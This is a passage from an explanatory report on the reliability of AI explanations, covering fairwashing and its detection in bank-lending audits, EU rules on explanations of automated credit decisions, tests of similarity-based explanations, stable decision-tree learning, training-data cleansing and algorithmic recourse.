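Anyone who can calculate fidelity already has the black box's decisions, so a simpler check is to compare the two groups' approval rates directly. With the bank's 1,000 applicants, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the auditor would find the problem without a surrogate. To find out whether the bank's model treats two groups equally, the auditor should test the model's own decisions and treat the explanation as a separate matter.

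However, direct testing requires the auditor to know each applicant's group, which may be sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets more companies process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, one of which is that no other party may access the data. The rule therefore helps a bank test itself, but an outside auditor seems to need another legal basis.

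The auditor also needs decisions on applicants outside the suing group. In both fairwashing papers, that group is a subset of the dataset and includes people with favourable decisions, but real complainants would mostly be people the bank had refused. If the whole group had been refused, the approval rate would be zero for every demographic, so the gap in approval rates would also be zero, however unfair the model.

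Finally, auditors need to see the decisions that customers actually get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) studies a company that gives auditors access to a fair model and uses an unfair one on its customers. The company is fairwashing the model's answers rather than an explanation. The paper proves that an auditor who relies only on the company's interface can't detect this, because the answers look exactly like those of a fair model.

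Their remedy is to cross-check the company's answers against a second source it does not control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources won't match perfectly even if the company is honest, so the auditor has to know how many mismatches to expect. In their test on the Adult Income dataset, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, 127 cross-checks of an honest company would produce about seven mismatches by chance, and many more would be suspicious. With 127 cross-checks among 750 total queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. It fails if the company supplies the accuracy estimate, because the company could then pass off manipulation as guessing errors.

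### Detecting a misleading explanation

The 2021 paper suggested that auditors check for misleading explanations by looking for subgroups in which fidelity is unusually low. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, including Aïvodji but not Hara, built a detector called FRAUD-Detect on a similar idea. For each group, it calculates how often the surrogate repeats the black box's approvals and how often the surrogate approves people the black box refused. It then measures how much these rates differ between the groups.

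In the bank example, the misleading surrogate approves everyone the forest approved, in both groups. It also approves 60 (40%) of the 150 minority applicants whom the forest refused, but none of the 210 refused majority applicants. The detector checks for this kind of imbalance.

An honest surrogate can also understate the gap. Suppose that, in both groups, it repeats 95% of the forest's approvals and wrongly approves 5% of its refusals. It then approves 68% of the majority and 50% of the minority, so its gap is 18 points instead of the forest's 20. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate shrinks the gap somewhat even when its error rates are equal across groups. The misleading surrogate shows no gap at all, although its fidelity is 94%, only one point below the honest surrogate's 95%.

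The detector therefore needs a threshold that allows for honest error. The team tested how much unfairness a company could hide if it knew about the detector. On COMPAS, one black box had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2 on the detector's scale, a surrogate with no gap could escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap a high-fidelity surrogate could have without being detected was 10.7 points. The team calls the detector robust, but even with the lower threshold, a company could hide half of the unfairness in this case. A suitable threshold also varies with the data and the type of model.

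The detector works only for demographic parity and yes-or-no decisions. The auditor also needs each person's group and the black box's real decisions, which are enough to measure the gap between groups directly. The detector adds evidence that the explanation misrepresents how the black box treats one group, but it can't establish that the company intended this.

### Real cases and European law

Neither fairwashing paper documents a real company doing this. The company in the 2019 paper is hypothetical, and the researchers trained all the models themselves. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the two nearest real cases in this literature as evidence that the threat is more than theoretical. Researchers found that TikTok's official data interface did not match what users saw during the 2024 European elections, and there were similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. But these mismatches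 concern data, not explanations of a model, and a mismatch alone does not prove deceit. Fairwashing is also hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

The law has become clearer since 2019. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The description must let the customer understand which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may help.

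The words "actually applied" narrow the loophole considerably. If the bank's forest relies on postcode and its surrogate relies on income, the surrogate does not describe what the bank did, however high its fidelity. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see, so someone outside the company has a chance to check it. But the press release contains no test for whether an explanation is true, and an explanation of one person's decision does not show how the model treats groups.

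Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, who can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The wording covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a model's output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it too sets no standard for fidelity.

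Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not postponed. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the category that includes access to essential services. It is therefore unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 before then, even though it formally applies.

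Even after that date, it may not cover every lender. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to high-risk systems in service before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installed its forest in 2026 and never significantly changed the design might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Its customers would have to rely on the GDPR and the 2025 ruling.

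## How can an explanation be tested and made more reliable?

An explanation can also mislead even when everyone is honest. The bank might justify a refusal with a barely relevant past case, or publish rules that would have been quite different without a few of the records. Hara has worked on both problems, and on using explanations to find and fix faults in the model.

### Testing explanations that show similar cases

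A similarity-based explanation justifies a prediction by showing a similar example from the training data. The bank could tell the refused applicant about a past borrower who had a similar income and debts and defaulted. Hara's PRESTO report gives the example of a model that labels a photo as a lapwing. If the model also shows a lapwing from its training data, a user who knows nothing about birds can compare the two photos.

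*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), which Hara co-wrote, used three tests to compare 14 ways of calculating similarity.

- **Model randomization test.** The researchers rank the training examples by similarity twice, once with the trained model and once with an untrained model whose parameters are random. If the rankings largely agree, the explanation has little to do with the model.
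- **Identical class test.** The most similar training example must belong to the class the model predicted. "This is a cat because a similar image was a dog" fails.
- **Identical subclass test.** The researchers randomly merge the original classes into two large ones, so that cats and frogs might both end up in class A. They train a model to tell A from B and look only at its correct predictions. If the test image is a cat, the most similar example must be a cat, and a frog fails even though it is also in A.

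The best measure overall was the cosine similarity of loss gradients. The loss is a number for how wrong the model is on an example. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, training on either would push the model in the same direction. For a new case, the predicted class stands in for the unknown true one. The similarity of gradients *g* and *h* is

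cos(*g*, *h*) = (*g* · *h*) ÷ (‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*‖)

The dot product *g* · *h* multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. Dividing by the lengths is called normalising, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose the refused applicant's gradient is (1, 1):

| Past borrower | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | (10, −2) | 8 | 0.55 |

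The dot product can rank a training example as more similar to the test case just because its gradient is long, even if that gradient points in a different direction. Normalising removes the effect of length, so the example whose gradient is closer in direction ranks higher. Long gradients tend to come from unusual examples or ones the model gets badly wrong. In the experiments, gradient measures without normalisation kept selecting the same few extreme examples, whatever the class of the test case.

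These are average success rates over six datasets of images, text and tables:

| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of all the network's hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |

The influence function estimates how much worse the model would do on the test case without a given training example. The hidden-layer measure did nearly as well as the best measure on subclasses, but it failed the randomization test. On handwritten digits, its rankings for trained and untrained networks had a correlation of 0.78.

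A method that picked any random training example with the predicted class would score 100%, so the 99.6% is less impressive than it looks. The subclass test is more informative, and its results vary a lot. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photos, the gradient cosine succeeded only 39% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. About half of the explanations would therefore show an example from a different subclass, such as a frog to explain a cat.

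An example that matches the predicted class will seem to support the prediction even when it is wrong. One small network classified 72% of the CIFAR10 photos correctly, but the example chosen by gradient cosine belonged to the predicted class 99% of the time, so nearly all of the network's mistakes came with a supporting example. A user may notice that two photos look nothing alike, but a mismatch between two loan files is harder to spot.

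Hanawa and colleagues describe the tests as minimal requirements, so failing one is a good reason to reject a measure, but passing all three does not prove that the example affected the prediction. The experiments involved no users, so they also don't show whether the example helps people tell good predictions from bad ones. The paper cites an earlier finding that people trust predictions more when shown similar cases than when shown a list of important features, but people who trust predictions more do not necessarily judge them better.

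### Keeping a decision tree stable

Even a model that needs no separate explanation can give unreliable reasons. If the bank uses a single decision tree, anyone can read it, but deleting a few records and retraining may produce a tree with different questions. Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, measure this by the expected change in the tree when one random training record is removed:

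average sensitivity = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*(*T*, *T*₋ᵢ)

Here *T* is the tree learned from all *n* records and *T*₋ᵢ is the tree learned without record *i*. The distance *d* is the number of questions and answers in both trees that fall outside the part they share from the top down. Suppose the first question in both trees is whether someone has missed a payment, and anyone who has is refused. For everyone else, the next question is about debts in one tree and income in the other. Each tree has one question and two answers below the shared part, so the distance is six. If the first questions were different, all ten questions and answers would count. Two trees can be far apart even if they lead to the same decision for everyone. Hara and Yoshida consider this an advantage because the reader sees different reasons.

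An ordinary tree learner is greedy, so it picks the highest-scoring question at each point. In Hara and Yoshida's example, one question classifies 90 records correctly and another 89. After some records are removed, the first scores 85 and the second 86. The learner then switches to the second question, and everything below it in the tree may change too.

Their learner instead draws a question at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Here λ is 2 ln *m* ÷ (ε × best score), where *m* is the number of candidate questions and ε sets how much accuracy the user will risk for stability. With these two questions and ε = 0.3, the learner picks the first one 51% of the time before the removal and 49% after. Independent draws could still differ, even on identical data, so Hara and Yoshida reuse the same random numbers when they retrain. A small shift in the probabilities then rarely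 changes the choice.

However, the method sometimes chooses a weaker question. In the same setting, about 9% of the time it would choose a question that classified only 45 records correctly over one that classified 90 correctly. A larger ε makes the tree more stable but makes such choices more common.

Hara and Yoshida prove a limit on how much accuracy their tree learner loses, but the version with the strong guarantee is too slow for large datasets. The practical version scores each question on its own, and its guarantee only compares the result with the best tree with a single question, so the experiments are better evidence. On breast cancer data, they removed a random 10% of the training records 100 times, with ε = 0.3. Their learner reproduced the original tree exactly 72 times, and the greedy learner did so 10 times.

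On the two small datasets, stability improved only once ε rose above about 0.1, and accuracy on the training data began to fall at the same point. On six larger datasets, the loss of accuracy on new data was limited. On one of them, the stable trees tended to be more accurate than the greedy ones, perhaps because the greedy learner's ten-level trees had fitted noise.

A stable tree is not necessarily the right one. When two questions score 90 and 89, the data barely favour either, and the learner uses random numbers to choose between them. A bank that started with different random numbers might get a different tree that was just as stable. A stable learner shows users only one of these trees, while Hara's earlier work on listing many good models shows them the alternatives. Average sensitivity also covers only random removals of data, not changes such as a recession that alters who repays,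 in which case the tree should change.

### Tracing mistakes to the training data

Sometimes the fault is in the examples the model learned from. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) presents a method that suggests which training examples make a model worse, so that even a non-expert can inspect them and remove the bad ones.

Retraining the model without each example in turn would show how each one affects it, but 50,000 examples would require 50,000 training runs. The influence function avoids the retraining, but its theory assumes that training has found the exact best parameters and that the loss has a simple bowl shape. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Hara and colleagues use the history of the training run instead.

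Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in many small steps. At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, calculates their average gradient, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The method saves the batch, step size and parameters at every step, then estimates how the final model would differ if one example had been left out of training.

In a model with one parameter, a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch, an example with a gradient of 2 lowers the parameter by 0.2. Without that example, the parameter would be 0.2 higher. Each later step multiplies this difference by roughly 1 − 0.1*H*, where *H* is the curvature of the loss, or how fast its gradient changes. If *H* is 1, two more steps reduce the difference to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. If the loss on a separate validation set falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in the parameter, removing the example would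 lower that loss by about 0.081, so the example is harmful.

For a real model, the algorithm starts with the validation loss and works backwards through the saved steps. One backward pass gives an estimate for every training example.

To check the estimates, Hara and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples, then retrained them leaving out one example at a time. For logistic regression, the estimated and true rankings correlated at 0.93 to 0.95. For small neural networks the correlation was lower, at 0.45 to 0.75, though the influence function did worse, at 0.27 to 0.54.

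They then removed the 100 most harmful examples, at most 0.25% of the training data, from CIFAR10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The error rate on new images fell in 26 of 30 runs on CIFAR10 and 25 of 30 on MNIST. Retracing only the last pass through the data worked about as well and needed much less storage. Removing images that simply looked odd did not significantly help. One standard outlier detector picked photos with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while the new method found images with confusing shapes.

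The algorithm uses the validation set to measure harm. If nearly all the bank's validation records come from one group, examples that help the model assess another group could look useless or harmful. A person who inspects the examples suggested for removal might catch this, but the experiments removed those examples automatically.

### From explaining a model to correcting it

In the final report for his KAKENHI project on explanation-guided development, Hara lists data cleansing, its extension to similarity-based explanation, and ways of correcting a model based on partial explanations of it. The project's listed results include two papers on correcting classification models, one using decision trees (2022) and one using rules (2023).

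The studies of data cleansing and similarity both use gradients, but the two tasks are different. The training example that most affects a prediction may not look much like the new case, so the influence function can fail to find similar examples and still be useful for cleaning data. It improved models in the 2019 experiments, though less than the new method did.

In the PRESTO project, Hara planned to use examples for correction as well, but this was harder than expected. From the middle of the project, Hara tried other approaches, including the work on stability. A developer can retrain a model to correct behavior that a user objects to, but if training is unstable, much else about the model may change too. Hara also worked with Naoyuki Terashita on tuning the settings that developers must choose before training, such as the strength of a penalty. Their method works when several participants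 train a model together without a central server.

Attempts to correct models often made them less accurate or changed their behaviour far more than intended. Hara leaves open whether a general method can avoid this even in principle, and expects a practical one to take several years to a decade. Research on unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model, might help in developing one. The similarity measure can already be used, but it needs too much memory to be convenient for very large networks.

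### Advice that improves more than the prediction

*Explainable AI and Its Reliability* (Hara, 2025), a review in a Japanese statistics journal, covers the main ways of explaining models and recent findings that these methods are not always reliable. Another paper from that year deals with a problem that remains even when an explanation describes the model perfectly.

Fujitsu works on algorithmic recourse, which is advice about how to get a better decision. The standard method picks the easiest change that leads to approval. Suppose the bank's forest is more likely to approve people with few credit cards, because careful borrowers in the past had few. The applicant cancels two cards and gets the loan, but is no better able to repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that recommending such a change amounts to telling people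 to fool the predictor. Their alternative requires a correct diagram of what causes what, which a bank is unlikely to have.

Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, a paper Hara co-wrote, propose learning from results instead. Their system advises applicants one after another and later finds out whether those who followed the advice repaid. It looks for advice with the highest value of

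P(the person follows the advice) × P(the outcome is good)

People are less likely to follow advice that is harder to carry out. If 80% of people would follow an easy suggestion and half of them would then repay, its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If 60% would follow a harder suggestion and 90% of them would then repay, its value is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but standard recourse would still choose the easy one.

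One version of the system estimates the chance of repayment for each profile it could steer people towards, and favours profiles it has rarely tried so that it keeps learning. Kanamori and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its average result approaches the best available as it handles more people. This version must be given a measure of how hard each change is to make. Another version learns this from experience but has no such proof.

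In simulations with credit, diabetes and criminal justice data, both versions led to good outcomes more often than two existing methods did. However, the simulations assume that a person who changes to match someone else's profile will have roughly the same outcome as that person. In the credit card example, this means assuming that cancelling cards makes people repay. The experiments show that the system can learn from feedback, but they are weak evidence that its advice would help real borrowers.

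Feedback in the simulations also arrived after about five applicants on average, whereas a bank may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid. Until then, the system has little basis for its advice, and the first applicants bear the risk. Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge that long delays are a problem and that tracking people's outcomes raises privacy concerns.

Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that will still be valid later, and report better results than existing methods in simulations. Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi (2025), in *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a model trained only for accuracy may leave some people with no reasonable way to change its decision, so they make workable advice a requirement during training.
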